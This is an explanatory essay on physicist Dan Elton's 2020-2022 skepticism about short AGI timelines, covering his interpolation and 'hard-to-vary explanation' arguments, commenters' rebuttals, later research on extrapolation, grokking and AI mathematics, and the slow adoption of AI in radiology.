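# Dan Elton's skepticism about short AGI timelines

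## Who Dan Elton is and how he thought neural networks generalize (2020 to 2021)

Dan Elton (born 1988) trained as a physicist, has worked on artificial intelligence for medical imaging, and writes the blog *More is Different*. In research papers from 2020 and online posts from 2022, he argued that making the AI systems of the time larger would probably not produce AI as general as human intelligence. But he called the arrival of such AI deeply uncertain and allowed that a breakthrough could come at any time.

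According to the Society of Physics Students' *Daniel Elton*, he earned his doctorate at Stony Brook University in 2016 for work on quantum simulations of liquid water. He then spent about two years at the University of Maryland applying machine learning to the properties of molecules, and in January 2019 he joined the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, to build tools that help radiologists. His blog is named after "More Is Different", a 1972 article on emergence by the physicist Philip Anderson, and is unrelated to Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI". He posts as delton137 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. On his profile on the audio app Clubhouse, he listed AI safety among his interests and pointed fellow AI researchers to two papers from 2020, which contain the theory behind his later doubts.

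### GPT-3 and the case for short timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do or learn roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Estimates of when either will arrive are called timelines, and well-informed people differ widely on them. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of 2023's fully remote jobs.

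In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge body of internet text. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called parameters, until the network's outputs match a set of examples. GPT-3 used the transformer, the network design behind most later language models, and had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains why some readers took GPT-3 as a sign that AGI was closer. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Its prediction error also continued the downward trend with size seen in much smaller models, and training it had cost only a few million dollars.

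The scaling hypothesis is the view that existing designs become generally intelligent when given enough parameters, data and computing power. If it is right, the main obstacles to AGI are money and hardware, and in 2020 both could still be increased substantially. Gwern had once been highly skeptical of the idea but now conceded the point to its advocates.

### Double descent and interpolation

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) also took a phenomenon called double descent as a clue to how deep neural networks work. Test error, the usual check on a model, is its error on examples that were not used in training. According to textbook statistics, test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of its training data. In large neural networks, test error starts to fall a second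 time past a threshold, roughly where the model can match every training example exactly.

Elton reasoned that networks in practical use have enough capacity to memorize their data, so they sit beyond the threshold. There they pass through each training point without the large swings between points seen in an ordinary overfitted curve. He relied here on the neuroscientist Uri Hasson and colleagues, who called this direct fitting. Elton took it as a sign that a network interpolates between neighboring examples and does not find a rule that covers them all. Interpolation has no basis where there are no neighboring examples, so he held that networks have "no hope of extrapolating outside their training distribution", that is, beyond the range and mix of cases in their training data.

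Hasson's illustration was a network fitting a noisy parabola. A simpler version, without the noise, joins the points on y = x² at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 with straight segments. The last segment runs from (9, 81) to (10, 100), so its equation is y = 81 + 19(x − 9). At x = 9.5 it gives 90.5, while the true value is 90.25. The error never exceeds 0.25 between 0 and 10, so the model would easily pass a test confined to that range. If the last segment is extended to x = 20, it gives 290, while the true value is 400.

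A user can therefore learn little about how a model works from good scores inside the range. Elton tied this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models with different inner workings fit the same data equally well. His own software for finding the first lumbar vertebra in body scans was an example. A radiologist counts down to the last vertebra with ribs and takes the next one. Elton's networks were brittle, so he suspected they had learned a cruder method, such as looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. He proposed that AI systems should have a "warning light" that comes on when a new case falls outside the region their training data covers.

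### Whether interpolation rules out extrapolation

"Interpolation" has two meanings in this debate, and Elton's argument switches from one to the other. It can mean that a model matches every training example exactly, or that a new case lies between the old ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) distinguish the two in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. Double descent is evidence about exact matching, and its test cases come from the same source as the training cases, so it cannot show how a model behaves further from the training data. The formula y = x² also passes through all eleven points, and it gives 400 at x = 20, so a model that fits the data exactly may have found the rule. Elton should have been more cautious here, because the Rashomon effect implies that the fit alone does not reveal the mechanism.

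Under the geometric definition used by Balestriero and colleagues, a network interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. For points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For 100 dimensions, that is about eleven trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. By this definition, networks that match or beat people at recognizing images extrapolate nearly all the time. Elton had suggested the convex hull as one way to trigger his warning light, though he added that high-dimensional data should first be compressed into fewer dimensions. On raw images, the light would almost always be on.

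That proviso matters because Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used compressed representations and got the opposite answer. He found that four to eight dimensions were enough to capture the activity of the last internal layer in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Closeness to a training example predicted a correct answer better than being inside the hull did, and more strongly in the better networks. These results fit Elton's picture of local fitting fairly well for simple image classifiers.

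*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves something close to the parabola example for plain feedforward networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It shows that the output of a two-layer network approaches a straight line along any straight line outward from the origin, and that the gap in slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the outputs of ordinary networks in the paper's experiments straightened out almost as soon as they left the training range. Such networks fail to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots correctly.

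The same work shows that the failure to extrapolate depends on the network's design. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with ones that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer one did not. Networks designed to operate on graphs found shortest paths in graphs unlike any in their training data, provided the researchers had built the right non-linear step into the architecture or the inputs. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) describes a similar theorem for networks that multiply features together. Elton had written that "specific details of the architecture are not important", which is wrong for extrapolation. It would also be wrong to apply the ReLU theorem to every network, since *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that it does not automatically carry over to the smoother units in common use.

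None of these results is about a language model. For GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis* gave the most direct reply. A network can store tens of thousands of sums as a lookup table in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, but the table grows with every new sum while the procedure stays the same size. With enough varied data, memorizing takes more space than learning arithmetic, and arithmetic becomes the simplest model that predicts the data. Similarly, fitting the parabola with line segments takes ten segments for eleven points and nearly a million for a million points, while the formula stays the same length. In 2020 this was a conjecture about what happens inside large models. But it gives a reason why fitting data would itself push a network toward learning rules, and Elton's first paper does not answer it.

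### Hard-to-vary explanations

In his second paper, *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020), Elton contrasted successful extrapolation in science with failures of machine learning. Einstein, for example, predicted in 1915 how far starlight would bend near the sun, before anyone had measured it. But a system that played the video game Breakout at a superhuman level failed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. One of Elton's own models, trained on explosives and propellants, predicted a high explosive energy for a sugar molecule.

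To explain the difference, he turned to the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good theories reach beyond the known facts because they are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling the explanation. The ancient Greeks, for example, attributed the seasons to the sadness of the goddess Demeter. Another god would have worked as well, and they could have changed the story if the seasons had come in a different order. The modern explanation uses geometry to derive the seasons from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which leaves very little to adjust.

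Elton split the idea in two to try to make it measurable in AI systems. Internal variability is how much a model can change inside while still making the same predictions. Its measure is the size of the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit the data equally well, though he acknowledged that there is no easy way to compute this for a deep network. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. Here he used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If p is the shortest program that reproduces the new data, external variability is the length of the shortest program that produces p when given the existing model. Low values are better on both measures. Extending the straight-segment model of the parabola from 10 to 20 takes ten more segments, while the formula needs no change.

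Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so Elton suggested approximating it by fixing a margin of error and looking for the smallest change that brings the model within it. He also restricted the data to what physical phenomena generate, because no algorithm beats any other when averaged over every conceivable problem. His measure deliberately ignores the size of the existing model, so an enormous table that already contained the new data would score perfectly and explain nothing, a problem he did not discuss. Training on ever more data about the world would also lower external variability, which is close to what the scaling hypothesis recommends.

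### Two ways of learning, and what they imply for AGI

The same paper contains Elton's first argument about the timing of AGI, in a section on the brain. He distinguished two processes. In fitting, a very flexible model gradually adjusts to large amounts of sense data, much as in deep learning. In conjecture, the mind invents an explanation and discards it entirely if experience refutes it.

He thought that fitting accounts for most of perception and movement. As an example, he cited people's difficulty in telling apart faces of ethnicities they seldom see, which looks like a model failing on cases unlike its training data. Later work on vision supports this view. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* found, in simulations of the chicks' learning, that direct fitting is a workable way to learn to see. The evidence for a separate process of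 conjecture is weaker. Elton pointed to calculus, science, and everyday questions that call for an explanatory theory, such as what would happen if someone poured bleach into a car's fuel tank. GPT-2 answered such questions very badly, and he noted that GPT-3 did much better but still stumbled. One would expect a larger model of the same type to improve in this way if fitting could do more of what he attributed to conjecture.

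Elton wrote that if the brain works by fitting alone, larger models and datasets can reach human-level intelligence, and superintelligence should come sooner. If hard-to-vary explanations matter, someone must first work out how a machine can generate them. He considered this a key unsolved problem on the way to AGI and thought disagreement about whether fitting is enough explained much of the gap between Deutsch's forecasts and those of other experts. He gave no date himself. He also allowed that a superintelligent machine might work quite differently from a brain, just as airplanes do not fly like birds. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, had speculated that networks would start to form "crisp abstractions" as they grew. Elton found this questionable because the features networks were learning in 2020 were so brittle.

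### Where theories come from

The argument that neural networks fit data and therefore cannot explain depends on a view of how people find theories. Elton took his view from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess theories and then try to refute them, rather than deriving them from observations. Popper's standing is disputed. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) notes that he is extremely influential among scientists but that philosophers consider his approach fundamentally flawed. The paper finds some support in learning theory for his rejection of confirmation.

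Even if Popper was right, Elton's conclusion also requires that fitting can never produce the guess. Popper left the origin of guesses to psychologists, and Elton himself remarked that the truth of a conjecture does not depend on its source. A network that recombines existing ideas might therefore propose good theories, and experiments could refute the bad ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes roughly this argument. It describes machine learning as automated induction and concludes that induction must be combined with experimental testing.

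In 2020 Elton listed evolutionary algorithms with science, among the things that can discover good explanations, and deep learning among those that cannot. Ten months after the Deutsch paper, he weakened this division. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) argued that nearly all successful AI algorithms work by variation and selection, as biological evolution does. They included gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly measuring the error and shifting the parameters in the direction that should reduce it, inside a larger loop in which engineers try different settings. They wrote that this is key to understanding why deep learning creates knowledge.

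Nielson and Elton still denied that statistical models have reach. A fair sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe would have been entirely white, because the black ones lived in Australia. The example shows the danger of a narrow sample, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on much of the internet, including the physics textbooks, could write a new chapter for them.

Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, took up Elton's argument and added a historical example. In 1801 astronomers lost the asteroid Ceres in the sun's glare after 22 observations. Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted an equation with six adjustable numbers to those observations and predicted where Ceres would reappear. His curve fitting could extrapolate because the form of the equation came from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Elton doubted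 that fitting could ever discover such laws, and in January 2022 he expressed a similar doubt about GPT-N, his name for a future, scaled-up GPT-3.

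## January 2022: why Elton doubted that a larger GPT-3 would be enough

Elton posted *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* on LessWrong on 17 January 2022. He kept hearing from AI safety researchers that a scaled-up GPT-3 plus a few fairly simple parts could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but he had never seen anyone defend this idea in detail. In one version, the AI researcher Connor Leahy suggested using a very large transformer as a world model, a component that predicts what happens next. A simple agent could then learn dangerous behavior quickly through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), since the transformer would already hold most of the necessary knowledge about the world.

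Elton called Leahy's argument "a super important point" before giving his reasons for doubt. He conceded that GPT-N or a closely related model could be one component of a dangerous system, much as the visual cortex is one part of a brain. He saw only about a 20% chance that transformers would delay AGI by drawing resources away from approaches such as reverse engineering the neocortex. Part of his motive was a suspicion that too much safety work was going into transformers, which he expected another design to overtake soon.

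### Interpolation in a language model

As in his 2020 papers, Elton mainly argued that deep networks interpolate, so GPT-N would have trouble finding theories that extrapolate. He thought dangerous AI would probably need such theories. He now went further, writing that no amount of data or parameters would let a neural network figure out that the trend behind a parabola is y = x². The two-layer network with squaring units that Xu and colleagues had already published is a counterexample.

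Elton suggested that transformer language models compress their input into fewer dimensions and then predict from the nearest known cases. He pointed to memorization as evidence. About 1% of the text that large language models produced without a prompt was copied word for word from their training data, and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, often returned memorized snippets. But the 1% figure doesn't show how a model produces the other 99%. Elton was impressed by GPT-3's continuation of an invented news story in which the credit card company Visa invades Taiwan, though he counted this as interpolation too.

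A commenter objected that the claim is false if taken literally, because networks see far too few examples to fill the space of possible inputs. If they interpolate in another space that they have learned, it isn't clear that this limits them. In the parabola example, suppose a network has learned the feature u = x². In terms of u, the curve becomes the straight line y = u, so extending the segment between the last two points gives the correct value of 400 at x = 20. Whether interpolation limits a network therefore depends on which features it learns. Elton did not answer this objection in the thread.

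Elton proposed a concrete test based on Galileo's observation that a pendulum's period depends on its length but not on the mass of its weight. He found it hard to believe that GPT-N could read about pendulums, arrive at similar rules and apply them consistently, at least without a huge amount of training data. He also cited GPT-3's score of 35% on conceptual physics questions at about high school level, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 barely beat chance on college physics.

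Those scores came from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which also tested smaller versions of GPT-3. The version with 13 billion parameters averaged 26.0% across all subjects, and the one with 175 billion averaged 43.9%. A weak result in physics could therefore have been the start of a rise, and later models did score much higher. In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023), GPT-3.5 correctly answered 15 of the 30 questions on a standard test of ideas about force. GPT-4 answered 28, which put it above the 96th percentile of students finishing an introductory course. By September 2026, according to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), the best models solved well-defined physics problems almost perfectly once experts had corrected errors in the tests and the grading.

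Textbook questions are still a poor version of the pendulum test, because the training text contains the laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) came closer by asking three leading models to work out and apply the laws of worlds whose physics conflicts with ours. Force equals mass times velocity in the easiest world, while the hardest has invented laws in four areas of physics. The models were better at giving the direction of an effect in the hardest world than at calculating its size. The study had only 45 trials, but it suggests that models now have more trouble applying unfamiliar laws accurately than grasping them at all.

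### Grokking and sudden jumps

Elton allowed one exception to his argument, grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later switches to a rule that works on new ones. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The transformer fitted its training examples after a few hundred steps but didn't generalize until about 100,000. Safety researchers worried that large models might acquire dangerous abilities just as unexpectedly.

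Elton expected grokking to be rare because two things have to go right. The network's design must be able to carry out the exact algorithm, and training must find it. For a transformer, he thought, the algorithm must break down easily into matrix multiplications. He noted pointedly that division was missing from the experiments. This was a mistake, since the example that Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* reproduces from the first figure of the original grokking paper is modular division. (With numbers that wrap around at 7, dividing 3 by 5 gives 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 leaves a remainder of 3.)

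In the same passage he discussed the jumps in ability between smaller and larger models. For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. A commenter pointed out that grokking happens while a single model trains, whereas the jumps are differences between the final scores of separate models. Elton agreed that he had conflated the two.

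The commenter added that strict scoring can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has eight digits and counts as correct only if all eight are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁸, which is 0.4% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. Elton had made a related point in the post when he objected to calling the jumps "phase changes". But as Windows on Theory notes, many real tasks also require every step to be right, so a model can become useful quite suddenly even if its underlying skill grows smoothly. The same would apply to dangerous tasks.

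### The Game of Life experiment

Elton cited *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) as evidence that networks can miss a rule they could easily represent. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. After each step, a cell is alive if it had exactly three live neighbors, unchanged if it had exactly two, and dead otherwise. Springer and Kenyon showed by hand that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, needs only 25 parameters to compute one step perfectly and another 23 for each further step.

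They then checked whether training could find such a solution. For each design, they trained 64 networks from random starting values, showing each a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. A network passed only if it predicted every board perfectly. With the smallest design for each task, three of the 64 networks learned to predict one step ahead, and none learned to predict two or more. More than half succeeded at one step with three times as many filters as necessary, and at two steps with four times as many. At three or more steps, no more than half succeeded even with 24 times as many.

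Elton wrote that "the network could not learn the exact solution", which is true of most of the smallest networks but not of the wider ones. The experiment also gives the scaling hypothesis some support. Springer and Kenyon explained their results by the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that some part of a network must start with lucky values, and a larger network has more chances to get them. They concluded that networks should grow to learn complex problems. However, the required size rose quickly with the number of steps, which favors Elton's view.

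Later work found that much of the difficulty came from the networks' design. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced the usual ReLU units with adjustable quadratic ones, and all 128 of their minimal networks learned the one-step rule. LifeGPT, a GPT-style transformer described in *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), was trained on 10,000 boards and predicted the next state of 109 of 110 new boards without error.

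A harder version of the task resembles Galileo's problem more closely. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) defined 262,144 possible rules and kept half of them out of training. A model was given eight frames of a world with an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight without error. A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right but predicted only 18.9% of the sequences perfectly. Larger transformers did not reliably do better, with success rates of 25.8%, 85.6%, 37.3% and 52.7% from smallest to largest. But the smallest one's success rate rose to 99.9% when Guo and Liu gave it each cell together with that cell's surroundings in the previous frame.

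Elton was right that good predictions can hide a failure to learn the rule, and that size alone may not fix it. But the remedy was a small change to a transformer, not a new kind of learning. These models had at most 6.6 million parameters and trained only on this task, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

### Many models that fit the same data

Elton's more general reason for expecting grokking to be rare was the Rashomon effect. Infinitely many functions fit any dataset exactly, so he thought gradient descent was very unlikely to find the one that had generated the data, and he doubted it would find even a good approximation. Looking for the simplest function might help, but he wrote that deep learning had no good way to do this apart from limiting the number of parameters.

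This drew the strongest criticism in the comments. A commenter whom Elton addressed as Jacob replied that regularization does exactly this. In its common L2 form, also called weight decay, training minimizes

E(w) + λ Σ wᵢ²

where E is the error on the training examples, the wᵢ are the network's parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two networks fit the data equally well, E is the same for both, and the penalty favors the one with smaller parameters. GPT-3 used weight decay. Elton first answered that smaller parameters do not save disk space or computation, but he came to agree that they make a model easier to approximate. He called his original statement "horribly sloppy" and added a clarification to the post.

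Another commenter noted that infinitely many functions fit the training data but fail badly on new cases, yet trained networks usually do well on new cases, so something in training must favor the better functions. The commenter also showed that Elton had misread a paper on flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error. Elton had cited the paper against the view that gradient descent tends to find such solutions and that they tend to be simpler. He crossed out his argument, but still held that networks trained from different random starting values often reach similar scores while failing in different ways.

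The commenters had the stronger argument. Elton's argument depends on how likely training is to reach each function that fits, and counting those functions does not establish this. In the modular arithmetic example, the network generalizes only if training includes a little weight decay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a network needs to memorize and the time it needs to generalize, so how often grokking occurs should depend on the training setup as well as the task.

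### Common sense, solvable faults and the next architecture

Elton thought it was very unclear how much common sense GPT-3 had. He suspected that people chose which examples to post online to suit their views. He learned more from mistakes no person would make, such as GPT-3's answer that a horse has four eyes. He agreed with others that GPT-3 mostly did quick, intuitive System 1 thinking rather than slow, deliberate System 2 thinking.

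He thought several other faults were solvable: false statements, contradictory answers, a lack of warning when the model was unsure, and biased or toxic text. He pointed to RETRO, a DeepMind model that looks things up in a database of 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as a way to supply missing facts. He also considered weak compositionality solvable. Transformers were bad at chaining steps together in new ways, but he thought hand-written routines could handle this in many applications.

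That last item fits poorly with the rest of his case. Reliable chaining is a large part of System 2 thinking, so if it was solvable, much of the gap he had described was too. Developers did make progress on it, though by a different route. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists giving models extra computation to "think" before they answer as one of the main alternatives to adding more data.

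Elton's forecast about architecture has failed so far. He named the Perceiver, Hopfield networks and energy-based models among the likely successors to transformers, but in September 2026 Guo and Liu still counted transformers among the conventional designs. One reason he expected transformers to be replaced was double descent, which he compared to a student getting worse at a language after adding flashcards to the deck. But Krakauer and colleagues note that ordinary linear regression can also show double descent, so it is not peculiar to deep networks.

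### New mathematics as a test of extrapolation

Open problems in mathematics are a demanding test of Elton's main claim because a model cannot copy their solutions. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), for some fixed ε above zero there are ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

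The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near a point, and if it is not zero, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map, as the mathematician Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Alpöge wrote that the map grew out of work by the AI system Claude Fable, and that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question.

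These results rule out the strong form of the interpolation argument, that a model can only return something close to what it has read. A weaker form is harder to refute. One commenter had pointed Elton to the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who argued that GPT-type models cannot get more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts people commonly use in the training data. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools in the unit distance proof were not new, although their use on this problem appears to have been. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But much human mathematics also applies known tools in new places. If that counts as interpolation, then interpolation can settle a problem that had stood for 80 years, and being limited to it is no longer much of a reason to expect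 weak AI.

Elton's standard was higher because he wanted theories that explain. In the post he quoted Deutsch's thought experiment about an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Its users would still have to design a spaceship themselves and know which questions to ask. The Jacobian result is somewhat like this. A person asked the question, and Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complained in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI had not explained its answer. They could explain which terms appear in the map, but not the coefficients.

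In physics, the evidence from late 2026 is closer to what Elton expected. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gave AI agents 56 tasks that 42 physicists had drawn from their own research. The agents had to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write it up. No setup passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, not gaps in knowledge. Even so, completing any of these tasks is far harder than finding the pendulum rule, which Elton doubted GPT-N could do.

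None of these results test scale alone, because current systems add reinforcement learning and tools to a large language model. Elton may still have been right that next-word prediction on ever more text would have fallen short. But his post doubted GPT-N plus a few simple parts, and Leahy's version of that idea explicitly included reinforcement learning. The more one regards today's additions as simple parts, the more these results count against Elton's skepticism.

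## Early 2022: the gap between AI demonstrations and real use

The last part of *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* turns from what language models can learn to whether anyone was making money from them. GPT-3's release had prompted predictions of a boom in start-ups. Twenty months later, after many web searches and several appeals on Twitter, Elton could not find one company making a profit with it. Microsoft did not release a product of its own until June 2021, when it added a tool to Power Apps that turned ordinary English into code for tasks such as editing spreadsheets. In December 2021, the South Korean company Naver said it was starting to use a larger language model to help with product recommendations. Elton liked both but found them underwhelming.

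Elton saw a pattern in which AI impresses people in demonstrations and then "hits a brick wall during deployment". He saw this all the time in medical imaging, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had published a list of seven ways of thinking that lead to mistaken predictions about AI, agreed with him on this point. Elton made an exception for AI that plugs easily into existing online systems, such as ad-targeting software. He also considered the cost of computing an obstacle, but he doubted a forecast that it would soon end scaling, because the forecasters seemed to have neglected improvements in chips.

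### The four predictions

Elton expected four uses of language models to move from the laboratory into commercial use within a year: slightly better video game characters, slightly better summaries of things like product reviews, slightly better translation, and better code completion. GitHub began selling Copilot, a code-completion tool built on Codex, in June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could summarize, translate and write code, on 30 November, ten and a half months after the post. Studios were still showing the game characters mostly as prototypes in 2024.

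Elton therefore chose the tasks well but badly underestimated the size of the change. He had pictured small improvements to separate products, but a single chatbot did three of the four jobs. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, calls ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July.

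Developers' revenue doesn't show whether their customers profit, which was closer to Elton's original question. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show a quarter of US businesses using AI. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* cites a 2025 IBM survey in which chief executives said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return over three years and only 16% had spread across the whole company. Yet 91% of organizations planned to spend more. The executives were comparing returns with their expectations, so their answers are compatible with companies having oversold a useful technology.

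ChatGPT also falls under the exception Elton had made for online systems. It runs in a web browser, nobody has to connect it to a hospital's equipment, and its users can discard a bad answer. His account of why deployment fails was better than his estimate of how much language models could do without facing those difficulties.

### Three failed or disappointing products

In a comment in LessWrong's monthly open thread on 18 February 2022, Elton judged AI progress by what people had actually put to use. His examples were Tay, Duplex and Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. He still expected transformers to provide value soon.

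The three examples went wrong in different ways. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. Google demonstrated Duplex in 2018 as an assistant that could telephone a restaurant and sound human, but a year later people were still making some of the calls. The retinopathy system had done very well in laboratory tests, then worked less well on poor photographs in clinics in Thailand. Only the last example clearly supports the idea that a model's accuracy falls when it is used outside the conditions it was tested in.

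Another retinopathy system was already in routine use by then. Johns Hopkins Medicine introduced IDx-DR at several primary care sites in 2020, according to its *Democratizing Care* (2023). Staff photograph the patient's retina during an ordinary visit, and the software reads the pictures on the spot without an eye specialist. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* lists the conditions for its use. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the software must have two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

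This is close to the "warning light" that Elton proposed in 2020 for cases outside a model's training data. The developers dealt with the difficulty by narrowing the system's task and making it refuse cases it could not handle. That approach is workable for one disease but would be laborious to extend to all of medicine.

### Medicine and Elton's answer to his own question

Elton made the argument at greatest length on 29 March 2022, in a *More is Different* post whose title began "AI for medicine is overhyped right now" and in which he went on to ask whether this was a reason to revise AGI timelines. The blog New Savanna quoted much of the post the next day in *AI has yet to take over radiology* (2022). Elton began with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five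 years, though it might take ten. Elton wrote that 4.5 years had passed since then, but it had been more than five, so Hinton's shorter deadline had already expired.

After three years of research on AI for radiology, Elton found that outsiders always thought hospitals already used AI heavily. As far as he could tell, only three or four applications were in wide use. They mostly did simple jobs such as spotting hemorrhages, and hospitals wanted them more for triage (deciding which scans a doctor should read first) than for diagnosis. He often heard of systems that did worse after deployment, though companies mostly kept quiet about this. He also pointed to Watson Health, IBM's attempt to adapt the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for medicine. IBM had just sold off Watson Health for about $1 billion.

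Much of this is an insider's impression, and the private failures are impossible to check. But the figures in Quartz's *AI promised to revolutionize radiology but so far it's failing* are consistent with it. US regulators had approved more than 80 algorithms for medical imaging, while the number of working radiologists had risen by about 7% between 2015 and 2019.

Elton attributed the gap to varied data, scarce data and the complexity of human biology. He added that radiologists have a mental model of anatomy, so they can interpret a scan taken with unfamiliar settings or an X-ray from an unusual angle. Deep learning models seemed to lack such a model, which follows from his view that they interpolate. He still thought Hinton's case that deep learning could automate much of radiology "remains very strong". He answered the question in his title with "personally I do not".

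Distinguishing AGI from transformative AI makes that answer easier to defend. Hospitals that cannot or will not use AI delay the social effects that would make it transformative, but a laboratory could build AGI while hospitals were still negotiating contracts. Elton was asking specifically about AI that threatens humanity's existence, and such a system would not need approval from a regulator or an insurer first.

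The missing model of anatomy is a different sort of evidence because it concerns AI's ability. If no neural network could acquire one, AGI would need a new approach. But the radiology systems of 2022 were mostly small networks trained for a single task, so they are weak evidence about the limits of much larger and more general ones. Elton had also argued two years earlier that networks fail on unfamiliar cases, so another example gave him less reason than most people to change his mind.

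His answer weakens the January post, which listed the overhyped economic value of large transformers among its main reasons not to fear GPT-N. If slow adoption in medicine was no reason to expect AGI to arrive later, the shortage of profitable GPT-3 companies was not much of a reason either.

### Radiologists since 2022

Hinton's longer deadline passed in 2026, and radiologists are still in demand. Mousa reports that American residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015. According to The New Republic, medical students had been asking radiology residents whether they expected to have a job in ten years, but The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* notes that the number choosing the field nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

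AI has spread through the profession too, though slowly. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York, reports that around 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025. It counts 253 newly approved AI products for radiology in the past year, compared with 25 on the market in 2016. Radiologist Andrew Moriarity, who calls himself an optimist about AI, told the site that the tools currently add to his work because he has to check their output.

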